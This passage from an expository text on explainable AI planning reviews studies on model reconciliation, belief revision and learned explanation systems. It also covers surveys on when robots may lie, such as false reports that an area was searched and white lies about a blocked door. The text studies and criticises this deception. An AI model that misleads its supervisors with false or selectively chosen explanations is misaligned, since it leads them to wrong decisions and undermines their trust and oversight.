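Spotting a better route is also different from noticing that a fact is missing. A supervisor who knows about the north and south piles sees no route better than the detour, so she has no reason to suspect an east pile. Participants with an explicable plan were in a similar position. If they asked about it, they lost five points and got an empty explanation, even though their map was wrong. They could reasonably have concluded that their map was right.

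The game didn't let people ask for more when an explanation was incomplete. Anyone who was still unsure could only pass and move on to the next map. Passing lost no points, but it rarely made sense. With a 50-point reward and a 20-point penalty, a pure guess between "best" and "not best" gained 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 15 points on average. Accepting an impossible plan carried a 400-point penalty, so passing was better only for someone who thought there was at least a 4% chance that the plan was impossible. The number of passes is therefore a poor measure of how many people wanted to know more.

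In about 40% of the cases where the plan wasn't the best on their own map, participants didn't ask for an explanation. The penalty for asking was small. Someone who asked on every map and always answered correctly would still have scored 12 × 45 = 540 points, just enough for the highest bonus. In the researchers' view, the most likely reason is that people have limited powers of inference, which the theory ignores. The researchers saw no sign that people asked less as their trust grew.

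In the journal version, Sreedharan and colleagues add that people who didn't ask may have been using a different model from the map on the screen. The results on what people concluded therefore cover only those who asked. Excluding the others is reasonable in a test of whether explanations work, but it leaves out the people whose beliefs the robot is most likely to get wrong. All participants knew the robot's map might differ from theirs, so some may have seen an odd detour and assumed something was in the way.

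Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. The same person could get complete explanations on some maps and incomplete ones on others, so these ratings don't show which kind increased their trust.

### Choosing between equally short explanations

A plan can have several minimal explanations, like the two pairs of rubble piles in the story about Dave and the swimming pool. The search treats them as equal because it only counts updates, regardless of whether they concern the situation, the goal or the actions. Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, investigated whether people also regard such explanations as equal. In their study, which used plans for transporting cargo, people preferred explanations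 about the effects of actions.

Suppose the office kitchen is locked and its coffee machine now produces only hot water. Either fact is enough to justify the coffee robot's trip to the shop. The locked door is part of the situation, while the hot water is a changed effect of an action, so people might well prefer to hear about the hot water. But someone whose lunch is in the kitchen fridge needs to know about the door. An explanation of the kind people prefer can also be false. For example, the robot could say that the machine produces only hot water when it actually makes good coffee.

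A designer could still use the preference to break ties between true explanations of the same length. It wouldn't have helped Dave, though, because both pairs of piles were facts about the situation. One pair still justified the plan after he found the gap, but only because of where those piles were.

### Do people change only what they hear about?

The search-and-rescue game automatically changed the participant's map, but only in the places that the explanation mentioned. Outside such a game, people who hear an explanation have to decide for themselves what else to stop believing.

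Theories of belief revision deal with which beliefs to give up when a new fact contradicts old ones. Most follow a principle of minimal change, which is to give up as little as possible. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, argue that model reconciliation has also relied on small changes to the person's model, and that people often make larger ones. The size of the change is separate from the length of the explanation, since a robot can tell someone a single fact and they may change five beliefs because of it.

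In their example, Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried, so she expects both of them to have insomnia. Bob tells her that Charlie doesn't, because he has a coping strategy. Alice can make an exception for Charlie, or she can also stop expecting Diana to have insomnia. Vasileiou and Yeoh measure the size of the change by comparing *K*, the set of particular facts that follow from her beliefs beforehand, with *K*′, the set that follows afterwards:

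D = |*K* Δ *K*′| / |*K* ∪ *K*′|.

At first, *K* contains four facts: two people are worried and two have insomnia. If Alice makes an exception for Charlie, she loses one of these facts and gains two (Charlie has a coping strategy and does not have insomnia), so D = 3/6 = 0.5. If she also drops her belief about Diana's insomnia, D = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

Their alternative to minimal change adds the explanation to the person's beliefs and then removes a set of statements, which doesn't have to be small. The remaining statements must be consistent and still imply the fact that needed explaining. This allows both of Alice's responses but doesn't predict which one she will choose, so a robot couldn't use it to work out what she now believes.

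### Three experiments on everyday beliefs

*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, none of which involves plans. In the first, which also appears in the 2024 paper, 62 people recruited online each had nine puzzles to explain. In one puzzle, they had to say why Alice didn't find it difficult to concentrate, even though she was worried and worried people find it difficult to concentrate.

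The participants all came up with reasons easily. In 416 (83%) of the 499 answers the researchers could classify, participants changed or rejected the general rule, often by adding a condition under which it fails. In the other 83, they rejected the particular fact, for instance by suggesting that Alice wasn't really worried.

Vasileiou and colleagues call a change to a rule "non-minimal" because a rule supports conclusions about many cases. They acknowledge that under a standard theory, giving up the rule is as acceptable as giving up the fact. Adding an exception for people who cope well also leaves most of the rule in place. So the 83% shows where people prefer to make a change, but it is weak evidence that they change more than they need to.

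In the second experiment, 60 people received a reason taken from the first experiment and were told it came from a trustworthy source. They then said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. By a similar count, 413 of 483 answers (86%) were non-minimal. The second experiment in the 2024 paper had almost the same design and also 60 participants, but it used only six of the puzzles, and 92% of answers were non-minimal. The later paper doesn't explain the difference.

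The third experiment is the most relevant to planning because the researchers counted how many statements people changed. They replaced each general rule with four specific statements. In one puzzle, these were that sugary orange juice and sugary cola each give energy to Tom and to Sarah. The 60 participants then learned that the orange juice hadn't given Tom energy, and that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. They only had to change one statement to remove the contradiction, such as the one about Tom and orange juice.

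| Type of puzzle | Changes needed | Average changes made | Answers with more changes than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two rules, one of which fails | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two rules, both of which fail | at most 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

People clearly changed more statements than consistency required, but many of the extra changes may have been sensible. If Tom has a metabolic disorder, cola probably won't give him energy either, so a careful person would change two statements, which is close to the average for puzzles of this type. The totals don't separate such reasonable inferences from overreactions, such as deciding that cola doesn't give Sarah energy. Since everyone received an explanation, the experiment also can't show whether people would have changed less without one.

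The result is a problem for model reconciliation, which predicts what a person will believe by applying only the robot's updates. An inference the robot doesn't expect makes that prediction wrong, whether the inference is sensible or careless.

### When the supervisor fills in the rest

On the numerical map, a supervisor who gets the minimal explanation, that there is rubble in the north and south corridors, may well think the disaster has left rubble elsewhere too. Suppose she assumes there is rubble on every route the robot hasn't mentioned, and that it adds 7 to the cost of the detour and 6 to the cost of the gap in the east wall. The table shows how she would then route a medic.

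| What she believes after the explanation | Route she picks | Cost she expects | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the robot told her | Detour | 9 | 9 |
| There is rubble on the detour too | North or south corridor | 12 | 12 |
| She has seen the gap and assumes it is clear | Gap | 6 | 12 |
| She has seen the gap and assumes there is rubble there, but not on the detour | Detour | 9 | 9 |

In the second row, two true statements and one wrong guess make the robot's plan look bad, although the explanation passes the formal test. She also sends the medic along a route that costs 3 more than it should. In the last row, the same kind of guess supplies the fact the robot left out, and she chooses correctly. An omission that would mislead someone who believes only what they are told may be harmless to someone who also guesses at what was left out.

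A monotonic explanation is only sure to stay valid as she learns further true statements, so it doesn't stop her from wrongly guessing that there is rubble on the detour. Even a model patch wouldn't help. The most useful thing to tell her is "The detour is clear", but this was already true in both models before the explanation, so it isn't a difference and none of the searches would include it. People often add such reassurances when they explain things, and these seem redundant only if we assume that listeners never generalise.

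A robot could treat the statements she might wrongly change as uncertain and look for an explanation that works in every case, as Sreedharan and colleagues do when they aren't sure what a user believes. But if she might imagine rubble anywhere, the robot would have to reassure her about every part of the detour. Asking which way she would send a medic may be simpler. If she picks a corridor, the robot learns that she believes something it didn't tell her, and can ask what it is.

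People may also invent reasons when they get no explanation. Suppose the supervisor sees the robot's dot take the detour and doesn't ask why. She might guess that there is rubble in both corridors, or that the robot is too wide for them. Either guess makes the detour look like the robot's best route. If she guesses rubble, she sends the medic by the detour, at a cost of 9. If she guesses that the robot is too wide, she has no reason to keep a person out of the north corridor, so she sends the medic that way, at a cost of 12.

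The first belief-revision experiment shows that people can easily produce such reasons when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted while watching a robot. In the search-and-rescue study, the people who saw a plan that looked wrong and didn't ask about it may have been supplying their own reasons, but nobody recorded what those reasons were. A robot that waits for questions can't tell whether a supervisor has guessed the right reason, because the supervisor doesn't object in either case.

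## Two systems that explain without a full model

People add their own guesses to an explanation, so a robot can't reliably predict what they will believe after hearing it. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that instead predicts whether people will find the robot's behaviour reasonable, which is simpler. The system has no estimate of the person's mental model and learns from the reactions of earlier listeners. Another system, published in 2020, explains a game-playing agent whose model of the game people can't read. It gives reasons in words the user supplies, although the agent may never have used similar concepts to choose its moves.

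### Learning from people's reactions

The 2019 example is a warehouse robot that carries packages from racks to a chute. It recharges at a docking station, where it also has to take fragile boxes for inspection. A new employee sees it turn off towards the station and doesn't know why. Telling him everything in the robot's model would probably overwhelm him, but explaining only the odd step may not help. If he thinks the battery is full, he will still be puzzled after hearing that the station recharges the robot.

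The robot sometimes slips, so the same action can have different results. The system therefore uses a Markov decision process, a planning model that gives each possible result a probability and a reward. The solution to this model is a policy, which specifies an action for every state. The system explains only the trips the employee has watched, because explaining the whole policy would mean justifying what the robot would do in situations he may never see.

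It works as follows:

1. The designers list messages about the robot's model, such as "the robot slips on grey cells with probability 0.25", and give each one a cost.
2. They show people a random selection of these messages and then a trip by the robot.
3. The people mark each step of the trip as reasonable or odd.
4. A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort cases into categories, learns to predict these marks from the step and the messages.
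5. To explain a new trip, a search looks for the set of messages *M* that minimises

C(*M*) + α × Σ (1 − L(step, *M*)).

C(*M*) is the cost of the messages. L is the classifier's prediction, 1 for a reasonable step and 0 for an odd one, so the sum counts the steps that still look odd. The designer sets the weight α. Suppose the detour has three odd-looking steps, each message has a cost of 1 and α is 1. Saying nothing gives a total of 3. If the message "Fragile boxes need inspection at the station" makes all three steps look reasonable, sending it gives a total of 1. Adding a second message, that this box is fragile, would raise the total to 2, so the search leaves it out. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues give a stricter version, which looks for the lowest-cost messages that make every step look reasonable.

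The marks resemble the labels that people give to actions in explicable planning, but here they can change with what the person has been told. They are easier to collect because every trip comes from the robot's best policy, so the researchers don't need examples of bad behaviour. The drawback is that the classifier isn't trained to predict whether the same messages would also lead people to approve a bad plan.

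The method assumes that the order of the messages doesn't matter and that future users think like the people who supplied the marks. If users differ, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting them into groups and training a classifier for each group.

### One message was enough

The researchers first tested the method on simulated users in three tasks: driving a taxi, crossing a building with four rooms, and the warehouse. They created each user by randomly changing three features of the robot's model. A decision tree, which classifies cases by a series of simple tests, learned to predict the users' marks fairly easily. But the simulated users accepted every message and drew exactly the conclusions that followed from it.

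They then recruited 45 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants watched the robot carry a fragile box to the station even though its battery was full. They knew that it should take the shortest route to its goal and that it went to the station when its battery was low, so the detour should have looked wrong. They saw eight trips, and after the first, the researchers began giving them messages from a list of seven, in random order. In their analysis, the researchers left out seven people who had found nothing odd in the first trip.

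A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's marks had an average score of 0.935 on marks it hadn't seen. It also predicted that telling people only that fragile boxes need inspection at the station would justify the detour. The participants didn't need to hear that this box was fragile, because they could work it out. The learned explanation was therefore shorter than the minimal explanation, which has to supply both facts.

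The score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Most steps on a trip are ordinary, so a program that called every step reasonable might also do well. The test may also have used some of a person's marks to predict that same person's other marks, which is easier than predicting a stranger's. Participants also saw the detour repeatedly as the messages accumulated, so some may have got used to it. But the messages came in random order, so people heard the inspection rule at different points, which makes the finding about that message more convincing than the overall score. However, nobody in the study received an explanation that the system had chosen.

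### Are the messages true?

In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues warn that model-free explanations may no longer be true and may just be whatever users find satisfying. That concern doesn't apply to the messages in the 2019 paper, which its introduction says come entirely from information about the agent's model. Each message in the warehouse example states one feature of that model in English. None contradicts the model, though some may simplify it, for instance by saying that the robot can slip but not how likely that is.

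The warning does apply to the method, because the formula includes the cost of the messages and people's predicted reactions, but not whether the messages are true. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires the messages to match the facts, and they find the similarity to lying troubling. If the list included the false message "The chute is closed for repairs", and that message had a low cost and made the detour look reasonable, the search would return it. Truth again depends on which messages the designers let the search consider. They can keep false ones out by checking every message against the robot's model before adding it to the list.

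That check wouldn't prevent a true message from misleading someone. Suppose the box isn't fragile and the robot is going to the station because its battery is low, but the employee can't see either fact. "The battery is low" and "Fragile boxes need inspection at the station" are both true, and either could satisfy him. If the search ranks them equally, it may return the inspection rule. He will then conclude that the box is fragile. If he takes it away to inspect it himself and sends the robot to fetch another, the robot may run out of power on the way.

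The ordinary search for a minimal explanation would avoid this mistake. If the employee's mental model lacks a fragile box, adding the inspection rule doesn't make the detour the best plan, so the explanation would have to include the battery. The learned system can give the rule alone because it has learned that people fill in the missing fact. In the experiment that fact was true and leaving it out saved a message, but the employee's approval looks the same here, where the fact is false.

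More marks of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because people who can't see inside the box would keep approving. The researchers would also have to ask them a question such as "What do you think is in the box?" and train the system to avoid messages that lead to wrong answers. This would bring back part of the mental model the method was meant to do without, but only the part that affects what the employee does next.

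### Why not walk through the skull?

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a character collects treasure in rooms full of traps and enemies. A program that plays it may represent the game as images or as the 256 bytes in the game machine's memory. The bytes would mean nothing to someone who asks why the character jumped. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that answers in the user's own concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left".

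For each concept, the user provides examples of states where it holds and states where it doesn't, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The system also needs a simulator, which serves as the agent's model by computing what any action would do in any state.

In the example, the character starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. The agent plans to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and continue to the key, at a total cost of 20. The user suggests two foils.

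| Instead of jumping | Result in the simulator | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | fails | Moving left requires that no skull is on the left, and there is one |
| Attack the skull | works, but costs more | Attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500 |

The game has no attack action; the researchers added one for the example. Since the attack alone costs more than the agent's whole plan, the explanation doesn't need to mention the cost of any other step.

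Stating the condition identifies which part of the scene causes the character's death. If the system instead played out the foil and let the user watch the character die, the user might not know which part was responsible.

"Requires" has a special meaning here. A player can walk into the skull, but the character dies. In the experiments, the researchers counted an action as a failure if it killed the character or left it where it was, unless the action was meant to do nothing. Under this definition, the statement about moving left is true.

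### Finding the condition by trial and error

The simulator shows that moving left fails, but it doesn't show why. To find the missing condition, the system proceeds as follows:

1. List the concepts that don't hold in the state where the action failed. Any of them might be the missing condition.
2. Take random steps from states on the plan or the foil to reach other states nearby.
3. Whenever the action works in one of these states, cross out every listed concept that doesn't hold there, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
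4. Stop after a fixed number of samples and return a concept that is still on the list.

Suppose the user's concepts include "no skull on the left", "on an upper platform" and "holding the key". None of these was true where the character met the skull. The simulator then finds two states in which moving left works.

| State where moving left works | No skull on the left | On an upper platform | Holding the key | Still on the list |
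|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper platform, no key | yes | yes | no | no skull; upper platform |
| Lowest platform, skull on the right | yes | no | no | no skull |

If the system stopped after the first state, it might tell the user that moving left requires being on an upper platform. The second state rules out this explanation, which is false but would sound plausible to someone who had seen the character die on the lowest platform.

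If the search rules out every concept, the system can tell that the user's vocabulary is missing something and that it has no explanation to give. It can then show the user the state where the action failed beside one where it worked, and ask what is present only in the second. The warehouse system has no comparable way to detect that it lacks an explanation, because it searches only for messages that people will accept.

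For the attack, the system looks at states where a concept holds and records the lowest cost it observes. In the paper's notation, the abstract cost of action *a* given a set of concepts *c* is

C_abs(*c*, *a*) = min {C(*s*, *a*) : every concept in *c* holds in state *s*}.

For a longer foil, the search looks for concepts at each step that give the highest such minimum. It starts with one concept per step and allows more until the minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan.

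A sample can miss the state where an action costs least, so "costs at least 500" means only that no sampled state had a lower cost. The samples also come only from states near the plan or the foil. The statement might be true in this room but false in a distant one where attacking a skull costs less. A user who isn't told that it covers only nearby states could avoid a good move later.

Such errors don't affect the answer to the user's original question, because the system estimates only the reason. Before any sampling, the simulator has already established that one foil fails and the other costs more than 20.

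This method depends on the user having suitable concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as a bridge between unreadable models and symbolic reasoning, but notes that more complex environments may not fit such concepts at all.

### How sure is the system?

Sreedharan and colleagues want the system to give an explanation only when it is confident enough. They note that explanations made from the user's own concepts could easily reinforce the user's biases, which the confidence estimate is meant to guard against.

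Let *q* be the probability, before sampling, that a concept is a condition of the action, and let *p* be the share of all states in which the concept holds. If the classifiers make no mistakes and the concept holds in all *n* sampled states where the action works, the probability that it is a condition becomes

*q* / (*q* + *pⁿ*(1 − *q*)).

Successes are stronger evidence when the concept is rarer. If *q* starts at 0.5, ten successes raise the probability to 0.999 for a concept that holds in half of all states, but only to 0.74 for one that holds in 90% of them. If the concept holds in 99.95% of states, even 100 successes raise the probability only to 0.51. "No skull on the left" is one of these common concepts, because the character is seldom right beside a skull.

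The researchers tested four foils from *Montezuma's Revenge*, using ten concepts and their negations for each screen. The system found the right condition every time. Its confidence was 0.86 for one foil but only about 0.5 for the other three, which all involved common concepts.

The estimate was low partly because it is calculated for each concept separately, and so doesn't reflect that the search had ruled out every other concept on the list in each case. If the user's list is complete, the remaining concept must be the condition. But a low estimate is sensible when the list might be incomplete, because a common concept can remain on it just by being true nearly everywhere. A designer who required 90% confidence would have withheld all four correct explanations, but accepting 50% would risk giving false ones when the user had left out the concept that mattered.

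Confidence was above 0.99 in modified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version, each push has ten times the usual cost unless the player first turns on a switch. In another, pushing from certain cells has a higher cost. Students who played these versions supplied the concepts, and the system again found the conditions and costs that the researchers had built in.

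### Did the explanations help?

In one study, 20 people compared each explanation, which named the condition missing for a failed action, with a simpler message that identified only which action had failed and where. Nineteen preferred the explanation. If people had no preference, at least 19 of 20 would choose the explanation by chance about once in 50,000 such studies.

Another 20 people compared concept-based explanations about cost with a list of what each step in the foil cost. The evidence is less clear, because the paper reports that 16 preferred the concept-based explanations in its main results but 14 in its appendix. Chance alone would produce 16 or more about 0.6% of the time, but 14 or more about 6% of the time. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at 3.5 out of 5 for conditions and 3.2 for costs. Some wanted to know more about the model, such as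 which actions would have worked.

A further study tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants played the version of Sokoban in which the switch has to be on. Whenever they tried an action without meeting its condition, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group got the condition in words, while the other got a saliency map, a picture highlighting the parts of the scene that a trained agent would pay attention to, including the switch.

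| | Missing condition | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to finish | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average steps | 36 | 53 |

This is better evidence than preference or approval, because the study tested whether the explanation helped people do something. But in this comparison the explanation could do better rather easily, because telling people that the switch must be on nearly gives them the solution. Every explanation in the study was also correct, so the results don't show whether people would notice a false one.

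### Is an after-the-fact explanation a lie?

The agent that jumps over the skull may be a neural network with nothing inside it that corresponds to "skull on the left". In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues write that such explanations could be called a form of lie, because the agent never explicitly used the model they describe.

The skull explanation may well be true, and it isn't a lie in the book's narrower sense of a known falsehood. It is that moving left fails when there is a skull on the left, which is a fact about the game regardless of what happened inside the agent. The Sokoban experiments show that such explanations can be correct even when no artificial agent has decided anything, because the researchers produced the plans and foils themselves by playing the game.

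Miller calls this kind of explanation a justification, and Sreedharan and colleagues call it a "preference account". It is enough for a user who wants to know whether to walk left, or who is working with the system to find a better route, but not for someone who wants to predict what the agent will do.

The experiments used a deterministic version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the same moves always have the same results. An agent could therefore reach the key by repeating a memorised sequence of moves, without reacting to the skull. The explanation would still be true, since walking left would still kill the character. But if the skull started somewhere else, the agent would jump in the old place and might run into it. A user who took the explanation as the agent's reason would expect the agent to adjust, and might let it play the new version unsupervised.

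The paper acknowledges this danger. If the agent reasons correctly with its model, its behaviour will match the conditions in the explanation. If its reasoning is faulty, the explanation could lead people to place "undeserved trust" in the agent, and someone would need to test it separately.

The simulator makes one such test easy. A researcher can move the skull and see whether the agent jumps somewhere else, just as the loan applicant can produce collateral and see whether the loan is still refused. The explanation method samples states to find out what an action would do in them, but it never checks which action the agent would choose.

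Until someone has run that test, an explanation should claim only what the system has checked. The samples support a claim about the game, "Moving left fails when there is a skull on the left", but not a claim about the agent, "The agent jumped because there was a skull on the left". Similarly, when a language model writes out reasons for its answer, they can be true of the problem without being why it gave that answer. Users may not care about the difference, and *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) asked people whether an explanation is fine if nobody used its information while planning. But a user deciding whether to leave the agent alone with a new level needs the claim about the agent.

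## The survey on when a robot may lie

The question about explanations that nobody used while planning was one of seven in a survey about misleading a teammate. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked people because a planner can work out whether a false statement would get its plan accepted, but not whether the statement would be permissible. They first described the survey in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* and then published a revised account, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019).

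They recruited 147 people through Mechanical Turk and paid them $1 each. Participants read about two teammates searching one floor of a building after an earthquake, with little bandwidth for talking. They were in three groups:

- 49 people imagined misleading a human teammate;
- 50 people judged a robot that misled its human teammate;
- 48 people imagined misleading a robot teammate.

They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was "fine" to do the following things.

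| Scenario | What one teammate does | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | falsely reports that an area is already explored, so that the other searches elsewhere | 1, and 2 if the other is likely to find out |
| White lie | explains a roundabout route by saying that a door is blocked, instead of listing every pile of rubble | 3, and 4 if the other is likely to find out |
| True summary | explains the same route by saying, truthfully, that two parts of the floor don't connect there, without having reasoned that way | 5 |
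| Blocked path | blocks the other's way, so that the other has to open a door to which only they have the key | 6, and 7 if the other is likely to find out |

### Two camps

| Scenario | Misleading a human | Robot misleading a human | Misleading a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | split | split | split |
| White lie | mostly positive | mostly positive | about 60% positive |
| White lie, likely to come out | no longer positive | no longer positive | still positive |
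| True summary | over half positive, 15% opposed | about 10 points more support | about 20 points more support |
| Blocked path | ambivalent | more support | about 60% positive |

Most people either accepted or rejected belief shaping. The median answer was neutral, so neither side had a majority. When the researchers combined all the scenarios, the answers again formed two peaks in every group. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that the public has no settled view on misleading a teammate, whether or not a robot is involved.

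That conclusion fits the data better than their other summary, that most people were positive or neutral about most of the behaviour. Counting neutral answers with positive ones can make an even split look like approval. If 40% agreed, 40% disagreed and 20% were neutral, 60% would be "positive or neutral", but 60% would also be "negative or neutral".

The groups were small too. When 60% of 48 people approve, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, and a 10-point gap between two groups of this size on one question could easily be due to chance. The researchers report no significance tests. They called the 60% result for blocking a robot's path "significantly positive" in the preprint and changed this to "relatively more positive" in the published version.

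Approval was highest among people who imagined misleading a robot. This is understandable, since the robot has no feelings to hurt, but in Dave's case the robot misled the person by giving him a false reason for its route. The group that judged a robot misleading a person answered much like the group with a human teammate. People also don't always approve of lying to machines. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), respondents rated lying to one's own AI assistant to get different recommendations at 3.89, just below the midpoint of what appears to be a seven-point scale.

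### If the teammate finds out

The prospect of discovery hardly changed respondents' opinions of belief shaping, but they no longer approved of white lies to humans. The survey didn't record their reasons. Some may have been thinking of the damage to the team's trust, and others of the embarrassment. Whatever the reasons, question 4 is a better guide than question 3 to the lie about the door, because anyone who walks through the door will discover the lie.

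The true summary was popular even though participants knew that it wasn't faithful to the speaker's reasoning. Only about seven of the 49 people with a human teammate objected. The teammate in the scenario wants to know why the route makes sense, and the summary explains that. Participants might have been stricter if the teammate had been deciding whether to let the robot work alone, but no question covered that.

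The results for the blocked path are hard to interpret. The question was whether it is fine "to provide this untrue information", but nobody says anything in this scenario. Participants who disagreed may have objected to the trick, or may just have noticed that the question didn't fit. The trick also forces the teammate to do extra work, so the answers combine views about deception with views about imposing that work.

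All the choices were hypothetical, and the questions about lies presented the benefit as a fact. In Question 1, for instance, participants read that the false report "achieves greater teaming performance". They therefore never had to consider a robot that was wrong about the benefit, or a lie that did harm on a later errand. Someone might approve of the lie about the door and change their mind after hearing that a medic later took the long way round to the supply room because of it.

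Later descriptions of the survey overstate its results. In ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?*, Kambhampati says the researchers got a sense of "when people are willing to be told white lies", but no group in the survey judged being told one. Sreedharan and colleagues, who leave the ethics aside, cite the survey as evidence that lay users seem open to deception that is "guaranteed" to help the team, but a robot with a faulty sensor can't guarantee that its deception will help.

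### A spoken lie and a secret recording

In a larger study, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero and colleagues compared kinds of deception that the 2019 survey didn't. They gave each of 498 people one of three short stories, based on the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between robots that misrepresent the world, robots that pretend to have a state or ability they lack, and robots that hide one they have.

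| What the robot does | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Tells an elderly woman, Maria, that her dead husband is alive | +22.7 | 62.4 |
| Claims to be in pain while helping to move a heavy object | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Secretly records people while working as a housekeeper in a rented home | −74.6 | 78.3 |

People found the lie to Maria and the pretended pain about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points, so people can evidently recognise a deception without condemning it. Approval of the lie to Maria was positive on average, but opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points.

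The reasons people gave suggest that they cared about whom the deception was for. When asked to justify the lie to Maria, 98 people mentioned sparing her feelings or preventing harm, and ten said that nothing could justify it. For the housekeeping robot's recording, 38 people offered one of the common justifications, such as security, and 58 said there was none. The robot in that story seemed to be working for someone other than the people it was recording, and 111 people also blamed the owner or manager of the property.

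But the study used only one story for each kind of deception, so it can't show that hiding an ability is worse than lying. The stories also differ in who benefits and in how much privacy people lose. A fairer comparison would include a lie that served the owner and a hidden ability that helped the guests. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using several versions of each story.

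The study does give designers a reason not to assume that people mind silence less than lies, because the robot with the lowest approval had failed to disclose something about itself. The pool robot, however, kept quiet about rubble, which is a fact about the world. Danaher's classification puts such omissions in the same category as lies about the world, but none of the study's stories tested one of these omissions.

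Danaher considers a robot's false claims about the world ethically the same as a person's. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. People may assume that a robot gets its facts from the internet and is less likely to be wrong than someone relying on memory. Dave has a similar reason to believe his robot, which is inside the building and has sensors. If people check a robot's claims less often than a colleague's, the same lie will go undetected for longer and affect more decisions.

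### People who were deceived themselves

Reading about someone being deceived is different from being deceived. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025) reviewed research on human-robot interaction in *Deception in HRI and its Implications* and found 16 studies that measured how a robot's deception affected the people it deceived. They excluded studies in which participants only judged imaginary cases.

In one of the 16, a robot lied to people in a driving simulation about whether police were nearby. When they found out, they trusted it less, whatever kind of apology it gave. In a multiplayer game, trust fell when a deceptive round followed an honest one and rose when the order was reversed, but learning about the lies didn't make people less willing to play again. The game had no consequences outside itself, so the players lost little by continuing to play with a robot they trusted less.

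People can enjoy a robot's deception and still trust the robot less for it. Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by pulling the cone away as they reach for it. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a robot that did this with one that handed the object over without teasing. People found the teasing robot more enjoyable and slightly more competent, but less reliable, transparent and benevolent, and they felt less safe with it. Asking only about enjoyment would not have revealed these drawbacks.

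According to Esposito and colleagues, few studies look at robots that deliberately omit or conceal relevant information. So there is little evidence on how Dave would react if he learned that the robot had left a pile of rubble out of its explanation to keep it short.

### Should robots behave like doctors?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati look to medicine for guidance. They call it perhaps the only setting where people consider white lies acceptable or useful. That is an odd claim, since Kambhampati told ASU News that everybody tells white lies and that society would fall apart if we were honest about each other's cooking. But doctors have long discussed when to withhold the truth.

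Their oldest example is the *Decorum*, a treatise in the ancient Greek collection named after Hippocrates. It tells physicians to conceal most things from the patient and reveal nothing about the patient's present or future condition, because many patients have become worse after hearing such things. They also quote the nineteenth-century doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought a patient had no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. Both passages recommend only withholding information, not giving the patient a false reason, so they support the minimal explanation better than the lie about the door.

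The *Decorum* also justifies withholding news on the grounds that the news itself makes patients worse. That reason doesn't apply to Dave, because news of rubble doesn't harm a supervisor and only takes longer to deliver. The medical equivalent of the robot's lie would be a doctor giving a false diagnosis because the true one takes too long to explain. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that support for withholding even bad news has fallen significantly among both doctors and patients.

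Placebos come closer to a useful lie, because the patient's false belief is supposed to do some of the work. Chakraborti and Kambhampati list three conditions for prescribing one:

- the illness often responds to placebos;
- the alternatives are ineffective or risky;
- the patient strongly needs some prescription.

The survey credits this list to David Hume's essays, presumably by mistake. The lie about the door fails the second condition. Mentioning two piles of rubble instead is safe and works just as well.

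Placebos also depend on patients' trust, which will decline as people learn that doctors prescribe them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati use the philosopher Sissela Bok's term "cumulative harm" for this kind of damage, which no single lie seems to cause. The danger is greater for robots than for doctors because many robots can run the same software. If each white lie has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered in a fleet that has told 1,000 of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Every supervisor who hears of it then has a reason to doubt her own robot, even if it has never lied to her.

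The relationship between doctor and patient also differs from the one between person and machine. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe treatment as a performance that the doctor directs and the patient knowingly goes along with, expecting to regain their independence at the end. They accept that people and machines generally lack this understanding. A supervisor can't give up her judgement during the rescue, because she is making decisions the whole time.

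### Deception in dementia care

Dementia care is a better argument for deception, because a truthful answer to a repeated question can cause fresh distress each time. For *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2020), Casey, Lynch and colleagues held focus groups with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 carers. All of them rejected deliberate lying with intent to deceive, but considered a "good lie" or "white lie" acceptable in some circumstances. The two views are hard to reconcile if a white lie is also meant to deceive. Perhaps the participants used "deceive" only for lies that serve the liar.

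Robot pets raise the same issue even when no one says anything false. The care professionals interviewed for *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* paid more attention to residents' wellbeing than to whether the robots deceived them, and often went along with residents who thought the robots were real animals. But a doctor quoted in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* worried that using such robots amounted to deceiving people.

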